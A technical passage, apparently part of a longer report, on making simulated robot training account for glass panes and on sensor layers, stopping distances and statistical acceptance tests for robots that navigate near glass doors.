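When the tests show that the simulator caused a collision, the easiest correction is to add the missing panes to the scenes. Changing the depth readings on those panes takes more work, and simulating the camera's optics or learning its errors from recordings takes much more. All of these corrections depend on the simulator penalizing contact with the pane.

### Adding the missing panes

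The engineer places a thin solid box where each pane stands and gives it the real pane's frame, handle and stickers. Some doorways with the same frames should stay open. At three minutes per pane, a building with 40 panes takes two hours. The 800 scanned interiors in which Bono and colleagues trained their policy would take 200 hours if each needed five panes. For large collections, writing a program that puts glass into a random share of the doorways makes more sense.

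The engineer then has to rebuild the navigation mesh, because many training programs measure the robot's progress along the shortest route on it. If that route still runs through the glass, the robot earns reward for driving up to the pane and loses reward for starting the detour around it.

Added panes remove false shortcuts, but the simulated depth camera still measures them as perfect walls.

### Altering the depth on labelled panes

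To correct the readings as well, the engineer keeps each pane solid but changes the depth that the simulated camera returns there. The change depends on the angle θ between the line of sight and the perpendicular to the pane. For each angle, the comparison with real glass in the simulator audit gives the share of real readings that fall at the pane, a(θ), and the share that are missing, m(θ). The remaining readings give the depth of whatever is behind the pane.

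```
at the start of each run:
    for each pane:
        pane.solid = true      # never changes
        pane.pattern = new smooth random pattern,
                       values spread evenly from 0 to 1

for each depth image:
    front = depth rendered with the panes
    back  = depth rendered without the panes
    label = the pane, if any, that each pixel shows
    depth = front
    for each pixel whose label is a pane:
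        θ = angle of the pixel's ray to the perpendicular
        h = pane.pattern where the ray meets the glass
        if h < a(θ):               keep front
        else if h < a(θ) + m(θ):   depth = missing
        else:                      depth = back
    apply the real camera's filters and range limit
```

Suppose a is 3% and m is 10% at some angle. The simulated camera measures the true distance to the glass on about 3% of the pane's pixels, nothing on 10%, and the distance to the wall behind on the other 87%. Because the pattern is smooth and fixed to the glass, the missing pixels form patches that stay in place on the pane as the robot moves and grow or shrink as the angle changes. A person in front of the glass is unaffected, since the pixels showing the person don't carry the pane's label. The same steps work for a LiDAR, with beams instead of pixels.

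For a mirror, the simulator gets the replacement depth by rendering the scene again from the camera's mirror image, a point as far behind the mirror as the camera is in front. It ignores everything behind the mirror in this render and copies the resulting depth into the mirror's pixels.

The method renders two extra images per step, one of the depth without panes and one of the labels. If rendering takes most of the training time, training could take up to three times as long, although the simulator can skip the extra images when no pane is in view.

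The engineer also has to decide how many panes to include. In the earlier example, the policy lost 0.5 points of reward for slowing down and 10 for a collision, so it should slow down when more than 5% of clear readings have a pane behind them. If the engineer puts panes behind 10% of clear readings to give the policy more practice, it will slow down at every clear reading, even in a building where the true share is 2%. The engineer could instead keep the share at 2% and raise the collision penalty above 25 points, but training would then take longer because the policy would encounter fewer panes.

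The experiment by Jin and colleagues, in which half the obstacles were solid but missing from the map, is the best evidence that a correction this crude can work, though it used general obstacles rather than glass. The method also corrects only labelled surfaces, so the simulator will still return perfect depth for an unlabelled polished steel lift door. If the engineer measured a and m on a cloudy day, the values may be wrong in sunshine. Varying both from run to run covers some of that uncertainty.

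### Randomizing the noise

Adding random noise to every depth image needs no labels and costs almost nothing. Choi and colleagues trained their four-legged robot with a noise model that has three parts:

- Every pixel gets a random error with a standard deviation of 1 cm.
- Pixels drop out at edges. If G measures how sharply the depth changes at a pixel, the chance of dropping out is 0.6 × ((G − 0.04)/0.16)². It is zero when G is below 0.04 and stays at 0.6 when G is above 0.2.
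- False specks appear at distances beyond 30 cm, on at most 0.3% of pixels.

None of these depends on the material. If the simulator treats a glass pane 1.5 metres away as a wall and the camera faces it squarely, G is about zero everywhere inside the frame, so nothing drops out. The noisy image still shows a wall at 1.5 metres, with errors of about a centimetre and a few specks.

More independent noise would not help, because a real pane causes errors across a connected region. With the stereo camera from the earlier examples, a pane 90 cm square fills about 63,500 pixels at 1.5 metres. If each pixel has an independent 10% chance of dropping out, the chance that all nine pixels in a 3 × 3 block are missing is one in a billion. A network can therefore learn to fill every gap from the neighbouring pixels, but at a real pane those are missing or wrong too. Averaging fails for the same reason.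 The average of 100 pixels with independent errors of 1 cm is off by about 1 mm, but if all 100 measure the distance to a wall 4 metres away, behind the glass, their average is off by 2.5 metres.

The error at a pane also persists from one image to the next. Independent noise changes with every image, so a policy with a memory can average it out. But if a robot drives towards a pane for two seconds with a camera that takes 30 images a second, all 60 images may show the wall behind the glass, and a policy that has learned to rely on consistent readings will rely on these incorrect ones.

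LiDAR error also changes with the beam's angle to the glass, so a pane may appear only briefly as the robot turns. If simulated noise adds similar brief returns at random in open space, the policy learns to ignore them, even though such a return may be the only warning of real glass.

Choi and colleagues did more than add noise. Their network receives the noisy image but has to reconstruct the clean one, and an additional training objective makes the network represent both images similarly. These are the average success rates in simulation over stairs, gaps and steps, all tested with noisy depth except in the last row:

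| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Clean depth | 91.4% |
| Noisy depth | 94.5% |
| Noisy depth, reconstruction and similar representations | 96.9% |
| Clean depth in training and in the test | 98.5% |

Noise alone therefore produced more than half of the improvement. On the real robot, the three policies did about equally well indoors. On the hardest outdoor stairs, gaps and steps, the full method succeeded in 21 of 30 runs, compared with 16 for noise alone and 14 for clean training. These differences could be due to chance.

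The reconstruction idea might suit glass if the training scenes contained panes with altered depth readings. The network would have to reconstruct each pane from those readings, which could train it to use the frame as a clue. Choi and colleagues did not test this.

### Simulating the projector and the stereo matching

A simulator can also reproduce how the camera calculates distance. The developer first gives every material its infrared properties, including how much light it reflects and lets through. The simulator then traces the projector's dots into the scene, renders the two infrared images, adds image noise and runs stereo-matching software on the pair.

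This gives a reading through a clean pane, as a real camera does. The optics determine how often the camera fails at each angle, so nobody has to specify it. Stickers and reflections also have roughly the right effect if the scene contains them.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a simulator of this kind in *Close the Optical Sensing Domain Gap by Physics-Grounded Active Stereo Sensor Simulation*. Liang and colleagues later used it for comparison in *PRISM*, after matching its focal length and lens spacing to those of their real camera. Robot-arm policies trained on the simulator's depth images succeeded in 78.2% of real trials, compared with 53.4% for policies trained with random noise and 38.9% for those trained on clean depth.

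This realism takes a lot of computation. If the simulator traces 64 rays per pixel, two infrared images of 848 by 480 pixels take about 52 million rays, 128 times as many as one ideal depth image. Liang and colleagues call such methods "computationally prohibitive" but report no timings for this one. They also note that manufacturers keep some sensor specifications and internal processing secret, so the simulated software may reject a pixel that the real camera keeps. Even a perfect camera model can't reproduce the effect of a glass pane that is missing from the simulated scene.

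### Learning the errors from recordings

A program can learn the errors from real depth images instead of calculating them. Several recent methods use a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into an image step by step. Given a clean depth image, the model produces a flawed version of it. Researchers run the model on simulated images before they train the policy, so the real robot needs no extra software.

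*Stable-Sim2Real* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained such a model on scans of real objects paired with clean computer models of the same objects, so that it learned the difference in depth between the two. The paper found that real errors vary from region to region, but the first stage of its model spread them evenly across the image. At a glass door, this would put too little error on the pane and too much on the wall beside it. Training for the second stage gives three times as much weight to regions that another network can still tell apart from real scans.

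Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *DiffuDepGrasp*, avoid the need for matching computer models. They recorded 80 sequences of a robot handling six objects with a RealSense D455 camera and used a depth-estimating network to produce a clean version of each. Once their diffusion model has generated a flawed image, a final step copies only the flawed regions, such as holes, into the exact simulated depth:

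D = D_sim × (1 − M) + D_model × M

where M is 1 in the flawed regions and 0 elsewhere. In real grasping trials with 12 kinds of object, this final step raised the success rate from 58.0% to 95.7%.

The same step would probably fail at a glass door. A sensor reading that passes through the glass leaves no hole, so M could well be 0 across the pane, and the image would still show the simulator's perfect wall there. Zhou and colleagues say their method mainly reproduces holes, and they leave the distortions caused by transparent objects to future work.

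In *RealD²iff*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025) divide the depth errors by scale, using one diffusion model to add broad distortions and a second to add fine detail. They tested four policies on four robot-arm tasks involving cubes, a banana and a can, with 30 runs for each combination. Policies trained on clean depth succeeded in 144 of 480 real runs (30%), and those trained on depth with the generated errors succeeded in 407 (85%). The success rate in simulation was 87%, so adding the generated errors closed almost the whole gap.

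*PRISM*, from the same group, separates missing readings from wrong ones. A pretrained vision network extracts clues about materials from the colour image, a second network predicts which pixels will be missing, and a diffusion model adds errors to the rest. The researchers trained it on 45,000 images with eight NVIDIA H200 data-centre processors. The scenes included glass bottles and beakers.

These are the success rates on real robot arms, by the depth images used in training:

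| Depth in training | Zhou and colleagues, 12 kinds of object | *RealD²iff*, stacking cubes | *PRISM*, six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 25% | 38.9% |
| Random noise | 0% | 52% or 58% | 53.4% |
| Simulated projector and stereo matching | not tested | not tested | 78.2% |
| *Stable-Sim2Real* | not tested | not tested | 89.1% |
| The study's own learned errors | 95.7% | 92% | 92.1% |

The columns can't be compared with each other because the tasks and policies differ. Each group also set up the competing methods itself. The 92% for stacking cubes is doubtful, since another comparison in the same paper gives between 67% and 80%, depending on the policy. But learned errors beat random noise by a wide margin in all three studies.

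In *RealD²iff*, independent random noise gave 52%, and random noise in smooth patches gave 58%. Connected errors apparently help little if they fall on the wrong surfaces.

Of these tests, the closest to a glass door was a task in *PRISM* in which an arm opens a microwave, puts bread inside and closes the door. According to Liang and colleagues, standard policies often crash into the door's semi-transparent, gridded window because they perceive it as empty space, while those trained with *PRISM* reach for the edge of the opaque handle. With one type of policy, the arm completed an average of 3.7 of 20 trials after training with random noise, 10.3 with simulated stereo matching, 16.3 with *Stable-Sim2Real* and 16.7 with *PRISM*. Learned errors clearly helped, but the last two scores are so close that they give almost no evidence that separating missing from wrong readings matters. The grid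 also gives a stereo camera something to match, unlike a clean pane.

*PRISM* reports an average error of 5.2 cm between its generated depth and the real depth, counting only pixels where the camera returned a distance. The average could be this low even if the model failed completely at glass. If panes filled 1% of those pixels and the model were wrong by 2.5 metres on all of them, they would add only 2.5 cm to the average. The model also processes each image separately, so its patches of missing depth can flicker on a surface where real ones would stay put. In rare cases it mistakes a mirror for a window.

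*DiffuDepGrasp*, *RealD²iff*, *PRISM* and *DAWN* did not test whether a navigating robot hits glass less often. The first three used robot arms, and the fourth used a walking robot on slopes, stairs, gaps and steps. Their results show that realistic depth errors can matter a great deal to a policy, so the same approach is worth testing on glass doors.

A model would need recordings of glass doors to learn the errors that occur there. An engineer could cover a pane with opaque film, record its true depth from a fixed position, remove the film and record again. Seven angles, five distances and three kinds of lighting make 105 combinations, or 210 recordings per door. The film changes reflections and hides the background, so the colour image should come from the uncovered pane.

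### Predicting glass from the colour image

*Trans2Occ* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids simulating depth errors by training a network to predict, from a single colour image, which parts of a space transparent objects occupy. The simulator supplies the correct answers for training, since it stores every object's position. Yang and colleagues argue that simulated colour images are closer to real colour images than simulated depth images are to real depth images.

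The network was trained on 4,800 simulated images of glassware on tables, then used on a real robot arm without further training. It divides a space of 1 by 1 by 0.5 metres into 64 × 64 × 32 cells, or about 131,000. Almost the same number of 10 cm cells would cover a room 8 metres square to a height of 2 metres, and cells of that size are small enough for a robot to plan a route. But a flat pane lacks the curved edges that help make a beaker visible, so the result doesn't show that the network could find a glass door.

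### Scans of one particular place

A developer can also train the policy in a scan of the place where the robot will work. *Vid2Sim* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds simulated streets from video taken with a single hand-held camera. The robot's images come from Gaussian splats, the soft blobs of colour that make up the scene, and collisions are handled by an invisible mesh extracted from the same splats. The paper reports that success rates rose by 31.2% in the simulated copies and 68.3% in the real world, compared with training in earlier simulators.

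The reconstruction has no separate step for glass. A depth-estimating network guides the shape of the splats, so a pane becomes solid only if the network places a surface there and the splats follow it. Otherwise, the splats can still reproduce the frame, the reflections and the view through the glass, and the scene looks right even though the simulated robot drives through the glass door. The simulated depth readings also come from the splats, so a pane is likely to be either solid and detected or neither solid nor detected. Real glass is solid, but depth sensors often miss it.

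The same caution applies to the scenes in *EmbodiedSplat*. In both kinds of scene, the engineer has to make the surveyed panes solid and change their depth. Xie and colleagues already add traffic cones, bins and poles to their streets, so adding panes should take little extra work.

A policy trained in one building may also memorize where the glass is instead of learning to recognize it. The engineer can check for this by leaving a few glass doors out of training and testing the robot at those doors, or by moving some simulated panes between runs.

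### The dispute over realism

All these corrections make the simulator more realistic, but some researchers doubt that this is the right aim. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained navigation policies for three four-legged robots using two ways of simulating movement. In the more realistic version, a physics engine simulated the legs and their contact with the ground. In the simpler one, the simulator just moved the robot's body as the policy commanded. Policies trained in the simpler version worked better on a real robot.

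Their two reasons are that the detailed physics ran slowly, so the policies got less practice, and that the policies came to depend on inaccuracies in the simulated physics.

The experiment varied the realism of the robot's movement and left the realism of its sensors unchanged. Leaving out the legs did little harm because the navigation policy only has to issue a command such as "forward at 0.5 metres per second", which a separate controller on the real robot turns into leg movements. No similar component corrects the depth image at a glass door, so the policy receives the wrong distance.

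Both of their reasons still apply to sensor simulation. Tracing 128 times as many rays could greatly reduce how much practice a policy gets, while altering the depth on labelled panes would reduce it far less. A policy can also learn to rely on a noise model's flaws, which may be why Habitat's depth noise made the end-to-end policy of Gervet and colleagues perform worse on the real robot.

A simulator can also be realistic in some respects and not in others. What matters here is whether it reproduces the fact that a sensor sometimes reads clear where there is a solid pane. A simulator with crude movement and plain colours can do this, even though some with detailed legs and photographic images do not.

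To compare these methods directly, researchers would train separate versions of the same policy with clean depth, random noise, altered panes and simulated stereo matching. They would run the comparison once with equal training steps and once with equal computing time, to separate the effect of realism from the effect of slower simulation. They would then measure how often each version hit real glass doors that were not in the training scenes. If one version hit the glass in 20% of approaches and another in 5%, they would need about 75 independent approaches per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

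## Protecting the robot and deciding when it may run

A robot trained with simulated glass can still meet a pane unlike any in the simulator, so it needs protection that doesn't depend on how well the simulator represents glass. The robot can use extra sensors or glass-detection software, and building managers can mark panes, close off areas or limit the robot's speed. Each measure helps only if it takes effect while the robot still has room to stop.

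### Stopping distance

At speed v, a robot covers a distance vt during the delay t between measuring the pane and starting to brake. If it then slows at a constant rate a, its total stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 2.2 m/s, roughly the top speed of Coco's delivery robots, an assumed delay of 0.3 seconds and assumed braking of 2 m/s² give

d = 0.66 + 1.21 = 1.87 m

If wet pavement halves the braking force, the distance grows to 3.1 metres. These distances are measured from the front of the robot, so a sensor mounted 30 cm further back has to detect the pane from 30 cm further away.

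Delay often costs more distance than weak brakes. Guo and colleagues timed two glass-mapping programs on the same laptop graphics processor. Their own, GlassGuard, took 0.74 seconds per image, and a program that corrects depth images took 3.6 seconds. With braking of 2 m/s², the stopping distances are:

| Speed | 0.3 s delay | 0.74 s delay | 3.6 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.2 m | 0.4 m | 1.9 m |
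| 1.0 m/s | 0.6 m | 1.0 m | 3.9 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.0 m | 1.7 m | 6.0 m |
| 2.2 m/s | 1.9 m | 2.8 m | 9.1 m |

The real stopping distance can be longer if a pane comes into view just after the camera takes an image, because the robot then responds almost a full cycle later. With GlassGuard at 2.2 m/s, this delay raises the distance from 2.8 to as much as 4.5 metres.

Solving the equation for speed gives the fastest a robot may go if it can count on detecting glass only from a distance D:

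v = √(a²t² + 2aD) − at

### Ultrasound and touch

Glass reflects sound almost completely, so an ultrasonic sensor is the obvious addition. *Saranga* (2026) describes a palm-sized drone that navigates by ultrasound. The researchers built walls of clear plastic film less than 0.02 mm thick and moved them before every flight, so that the drone could not get through without detecting them. The drone succeeded in 17 of 22 flights, or 77%, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 92%. Results with glass may differ, but five failures in 22 would be far too many for a robot that passes glass doors all day.

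Hopkins and colleagues also tested their combination of ultrasound and a time-of-flight camera in real buildings. Its recall was 79% in a room with windows along half of its walls, 62% in a hallway with large panes and 50% on a floor built around a glazed central area. Between 83% and 97% of what it marked as glass was glass. On the glazed floor, seven panes had objects too close behind them for the ultrasonic sensor to tell the two apart.

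The program takes two measurements a second using a fifth of a processor core, or ten a second using a whole core. It needs one to three detections to confirm a pane of glass. At two measurements a second, three detections can take 1.5 seconds, so a ground robot moving at 2.2 m/s would need 4.5 metres to detect the pane and stop. The ultrasonic sensor's range is 5 metres, which leaves a margin of only 0.5 metres. At ten measurements a second, the same robot would need 1.9 metres.

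A robot can check whether suspected glass is there by touching it. In *Active Contact Engagement for Aerial Navigation in Unknown Environments with Glass*, a neural network marks possible panes in the drone's colour image. The drone stops its normal flight a metre from the pane and moves forward at 0.2 m/s until two flexible sensors, weighing 3.3 grams each, bend against the glass. This can take five seconds or more per pane.

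Checking by touch causes a delay but reduces false alarms. In one test, the network marked both halves of a sliding window as glass although one half was open. The drone touched the closed half, detected no contact at the open half and flew through. A planner that treated both halves as solid would have found no route. In simulated flights between ten targets, the average path was 288 metres when the drone treated all suspected glass as solid and 160 metres when it checked by touch. But the drone touches only what the network has marked, so this check doesn't protect it from panes the network misses.

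### Restoring the pane's depth

A depth camera that measures through a pane usually still measures the frame, the floor and the nearby walls correctly. In *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues use those correct readings to work out where the pane is. Their method needs no training on glass:

1. A neural network called Depth Anything 3 estimates a relative depth for every pixel of the colour image. It captures the shape of the scene but not the distances in metres.
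2. The program divides the image into a grid of patches. In each patch, it repeatedly picks a few pixels at random and finds the scale s and shift t for which s × relative depth + t best fits the camera's readings there.
3. It applies each pair of s and t to the whole image and adds up the differences from the camera's readings.
4. It keeps the pair with the smallest total and uses it to calculate the depth of every pixel, including those on the glass.

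Suppose the network gives a glass door and its frame a relative depth of 0.2 and a side wall 0.6. The camera measures 1.5 metres at the frame and 3.5 metres at the side wall, so the scale s is 5 and the shift t is 0.5. The pane is therefore at 5 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.5 metres, although the camera measured 4 metres through it.

The third step normally stops the wrong readings from spoiling the fit. If the pane fills 20% of the image, the correct pair differs from the camera by 2.5 metres on those pixels and matches it elsewhere, so the average difference is 0.5 metres. Raising t by 2.5 would match the readings through the glass but put every other pixel off by 2.5 metres, for an average of 2 metres. If the pane fills 70% of the image, the averages become 1.75 and 0.75 metres, and the program selects the wrong pair. The method therefore fails at large panes that give wrong but valid-looking distances.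 A pane also fills more of the image as the robot approaches, so the correction can fail when the robot is close to hitting the glass.

It also fails when the network estimates the depth of the background instead of the pane, an error that no choice of s and t can correct.

The researchers tested the method on 917 images of glass in scanned buildings. They found the true depth of each pane by marking at least three points on its frame or another surface in the same plane. These are the average errors over the whole image, as a share of the true distance:

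| Images | One fit to all pixels | Fit by patches |
|---|---|---|
| All 917 | 15.2% | 9.5% |
| 601 easy images | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| 316 hard images | 32.3% | 17.2% |

The method clearly beats a single fit on the hard images. It makes the depth worse on the easy ones, because these were defined as images where the camera's own error was already 3% or less. A robot could avoid this by accepting the correction only where it puts a surface clearly closer than the camera does.

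The averages include walls and floors, so they don't show what share of panes a robot would detect. The test also left out glass on which nobody could mark usable points, for example because the sensor had failed badly, and that glass may be the hardest to detect.

Most of the 3.6-second delay may be avoidable. Finke and colleagues used a smaller depth-estimating network, but they did not test it on glass. It processed four camera images at once in 50 milliseconds on their robot's onboard computer and in 99 milliseconds on a cheaper computer.

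### Detecting glass with the LiDAR and colour camera

*TOPGN* (Weerakoon, Sathyamoorthy and colleagues, 2024) detects glass from the bright return it gives when a LiDAR beam hits it at a right angle. It searches for a bright patch at the scanner's height with little return above or below it, then marks a short line through the patch, perpendicular to the beam, as an obstacle. It runs about 46 times a second on a laptop processor, so its calculations add almost no delay.

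They tested the LiDAR program on a small wheeled robot in five settings, with ten runs in each. The robot reached its goal without a collision or a permanent halt in 41 of the 50 runs. With two programs from 2020 that find glass in colour images, it succeeded in 10 and 8 runs respectively. Many of those failures occurred because the programs mistook open space for glass and the robot froze. The LiDAR program sometimes made the same mistake at a narrow doorway, where its line extended from the closed door across the open one.

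Weerakoon and colleagues also offer a proof that a path crossing none of the marked lines cannot hit the glass, but it assumes that the nearest point of every pane produces a detection. Whether it does depends on how the robot approaches. For example, if a robot heads for the middle of a glass door 90 cm wide, at 30 degrees from the perpendicular, the beam perpendicular to the door hits the wall beside it until the robot is 0.9 metres away. With a 0.3-second delay and braking of 2 m/s², the robot can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at 1.4 m/s or less.

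Guo and colleagues combine the colour camera and the LiDAR. A reduced version of SAM3 outlines the glass in the colour image, and GlassGuard searches the LiDAR points around the outline for straight edges, such as frames. It fits a plane through these edges and checks the plane's direction against lines in the image. It later removes planes that are inconsistent with other views or that cut across floor the robot has seen to be clear.

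They replayed recordings from nine places, covering 2.1 km of driving, through four versions of glass-mapping software. They divided the space into one-metre cubes and counted how much of the visible glass each version had marked while the robot was still a given distance away:

| Software | Glass marked by 10 m | By 5 m | At any distance | False cubes per frame | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
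| GlassGuard, panoramic camera | 48% | 71% | 85% | 15 | 0.73 s |
| GlassGuard, ordinary camera | 33% | 69% | 82% | 17 | 0.74 s |
| MonoGlass3D, a network that uses only colour | 12% | 35% | 61% | 290 | 0.13 s |
| Depth restoration by Zheng and colleagues | 17% | 28% | 44% | 85 | 3.6 s |

The last row may be unfair, because Guo and colleagues gave the program LiDAR readings instead of the depth images it was designed for.

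At 2.2 m/s, a robot using GlassGuard needs 2.8 to 4.5 metres to stop, but at 5 metres from the glass, the best version had not yet mapped 29% of it. Mapping part of a pane may be enough to turn the robot away, so the share of panes that endanger the robot could be smaller than 29%.

Glass can also disappear from the map after it has been added. Within 2 metres of the robot, the map sent to the planner contained 89% of the glass cubes, or 81% with half-metre cubes. The program's own check against other views causes some of the gaps. They typically last two to five images (1.5 to 3.7 seconds), and a robot moving at 2.2 m/s travels more than 3 metres in 1.5 seconds.

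### Marked panes, no-go zones and lower speed

A building's operator can make glass easier to detect by adding a strip that is opaque to both visible and infrared light, which gives LiDAR and stereo cameras a surface to measure. For a LiDAR that scans a single plane, the strip has to be at the scanner's height. A tilt of one degree moves the beam 9 cm up or down at 5 metres, so a strip about 20 cm tall is a reasonable start. If the operator uses separate marks instead, the gaps between them have to be narrower than the robot.

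A mark on glass that helps one sensor can hinder another. In two of the real buildings where Hopkins and colleagues tested their drone, stickers on the panes kept the program from finding the bright spot it uses to recognize glass. Each kind of marking therefore needs testing with the robot's own sensors and software.

A no-go zone doesn't require the robot to detect anything. Someone marks the surveyed pane as a no-go zone on the robot's map, and the planner rejects any path that crosses the zone. For an end-to-end policy, a separate program has to predict where each movement command will take the robot and brake before the robot enters the zone.

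The zone works only if the robot's position estimate is accurate enough. A 20 cm margin might be enough for the LoCoBot with its added LiDAR, but not without the LiDAR, because its position estimate was then off by about 40 cm on average. The zone also doesn't protect the robot from partitions installed after the survey, and the robot must treat an automatic door as closed unless it receives the door's actual state.

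Lower speed helps with every kind of sensor. With a 0.3-second delay, slowing from 2.2 to 0.5 m/s cuts the stopping distance from 1.9 to 0.2 metres. If the robot still hits the glass, it hits with about one nineteenth of the energy. The speed limit can apply only near surveyed panes, but it then depends on the same map and position estimate as the no-go zone.

### Safety layers that fail differently

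Adding a second protection is most useful if it detects the panes that the first one misses. If two sensors miss a pane with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss it with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each of two sensors misses 20% of panes. If their misses are unrelated, the pair fails to detect 4% of panes. With a correlation of 0.5 the pair misses 12%, and with a correlation of 1 it misses 20%, so the second sensor adds nothing.

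Two optical sensors can easily come close to the last case. In the trials by Chua and colleagues, for example, Spot's own collision detection failed along with the depth camera. Sensors that use different physics can also fail together, since a smooth pane at an angle reflects both laser light and ultrasound away from the robot.

Software layers can also share a weakness. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a monitor to recognize camera images that lead their simulated aircraft off the runway. When it detects one, a fallback controller takes over. The monitor uses the same image as the main controller and was trained on failures found in a simulator. A similar monitor on an indoor robot could not react to a glass pane that left no trace in the image, and it might miss a visible pane if the simulator had contained no glass.

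The conditions that defeat each protection suggest better pairs:

| Protection | Main conditions in which it misses glass |
|---|---|
| Stereo depth camera | Clean pane in front of a visible background |
| LiDAR brightness | No beam meets the glass at a right angle |
| Ultrasound | Pane at an angle, or out of range |
| Colour-image detection | Darkness, glare, or no visible frame or reflection |
| No-go zone | Unlisted pane, or wrong position estimate |

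Colour images and LiDAR brightness fail in fairly different conditions. In Weerakoon and colleagues' low-light test, both colour programs failed in all ten runs and the LiDAR program succeeded in all ten. Colour images can do better when the pane is at an angle. As Hopkins and colleagues carried their drone towards a clear pane at 5 degrees, an older colour-image network had a recall of 97%, compared with 83% for their own program, though it also raised more false alarms.

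An engineer can measure the overlap by recording both protections on the same approaches. If one misses the pane in 20 of 100 approaches, the overlap is the number of those 20 in which the other misses it too. The protections also have to stay separate after the sensors, because two good detectors don't help if both write to a map that erases the pane or both send their commands to the same faulty brake controller.

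### Designing an acceptance test

Which safety standard applies depends on the type of robot. For example, ISO 3691-4 applies to driverless industrial trucks and ISO 13482 to personal care robots. The engineer has to check which objects the current edition uses in its detection tests and whether it covers damage to buildings as well as injury to people. If none of the test objects is transparent, a robot can be certified and still drive into a glass door.

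A test for one particular robot and building can start with every combination of these conditions:

| Condition | Versions |
|---|---|
| Surface | Framed glass door, frameless partition, tinted pane, pane with stickers, mirror |
| Angle from the perpendicular | 0, 5, 30 and 60 degrees |
| Lighting | Midday sun, overcast, evening with the lights on |
| Speed | Half speed and full speed |

That makes 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 runs, in random order. Stretched plastic film like that in *Saranga* can replace the glass in the riskiest runs, once the engineer has checked that it gives the same sensor readings as glass. The test also needs runs at open doorways with the same frames, because otherwise a robot that stops at every doorway would pass.

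These runs are good for finding faults but not for estimating the contact rate in service, because difficult approaches are much more common in them than on a normal day. That estimate requires a second set of trials, drawn at random from the panes, routes and times of day that the robot will meet.

Suppose the robot makes no contact in n independent trials. If the true chance of contact is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

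p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 trials, the bound is 4.9%. Getting it below 1% takes 299 trials without contact, or 473 if the robot is allowed one contact. The engineer has to set the number of trials in advance, because anyone who adds trials until the result looks good will eventually pass an unsafe robot.

A strict test also fails many good robots. A robot with a true contact rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without contact.

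### Why repeats at one pane count for less

Sixty runs at one door share the same glass, frame, background and usually the same dirt, so they are not independent trials. If the robot detects the handle on the first run, it will probably do so on the other 59, and the result is little evidence of how it would behave at a door without one.

A common approximation divides the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1)r

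where m is the number of runs per pane and r is the correlation between runs at the same pane. Ten panes with six runs each make 60 trials. If r is 0.8, the divisor is 5, so they are worth about 12 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 4.9% to 22%. More panes with fewer runs at each give a lower bound for the same work.

If a robot will only ever work in one building with, say, 40 panes of glass, the engineer can test it at every pane and doesn't have to infer how it would behave at others. The engineer may still be uncertain how the robot behaves at those panes in other light, from other angles, and before and after cleaning.

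### From the test result to permission to run

Whether a 1% bound is good enough depends on how often the robot approaches glass. At 50 approaches a day, a true contact rate of 1% gives a 39% chance of at least one contact on any given day. Over 250 working days, the robot makes 12,500 approaches, so averaging less than one contact a year requires a rate below 0.008%. Demonstrating that directly would take about 37,000 independent trials without contact.

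Testing the layers separately keeps the number of trials manageable. If one layer misses at most 1% of approaches, and a second misses at most 1% of those that get past the first, the combined miss rate is at most 0.01%, or 1.25 contacts a year. Each 1% limit requires 299 trials without a miss, and both limits then hold together with at least 90% confidence. But the second layer's trials have to use panes and angles at which the first layer fails. Testing it on easy panes would assume that the layers fail independently, which the test is supposed to establish.

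If the operator can't show a low enough rate, the robot can still run if contact would do no harm, for example because it moves very slowly and has a padded front, or if barriers keep it away from the glass. Permission to run at full speed should cover only the speeds, lighting and kinds of pane tested. It should lapse when someone changes the sensors, their filters, the policy or the braking. The robot should slow down or stop whenever a protection that the calculation relies on fails.
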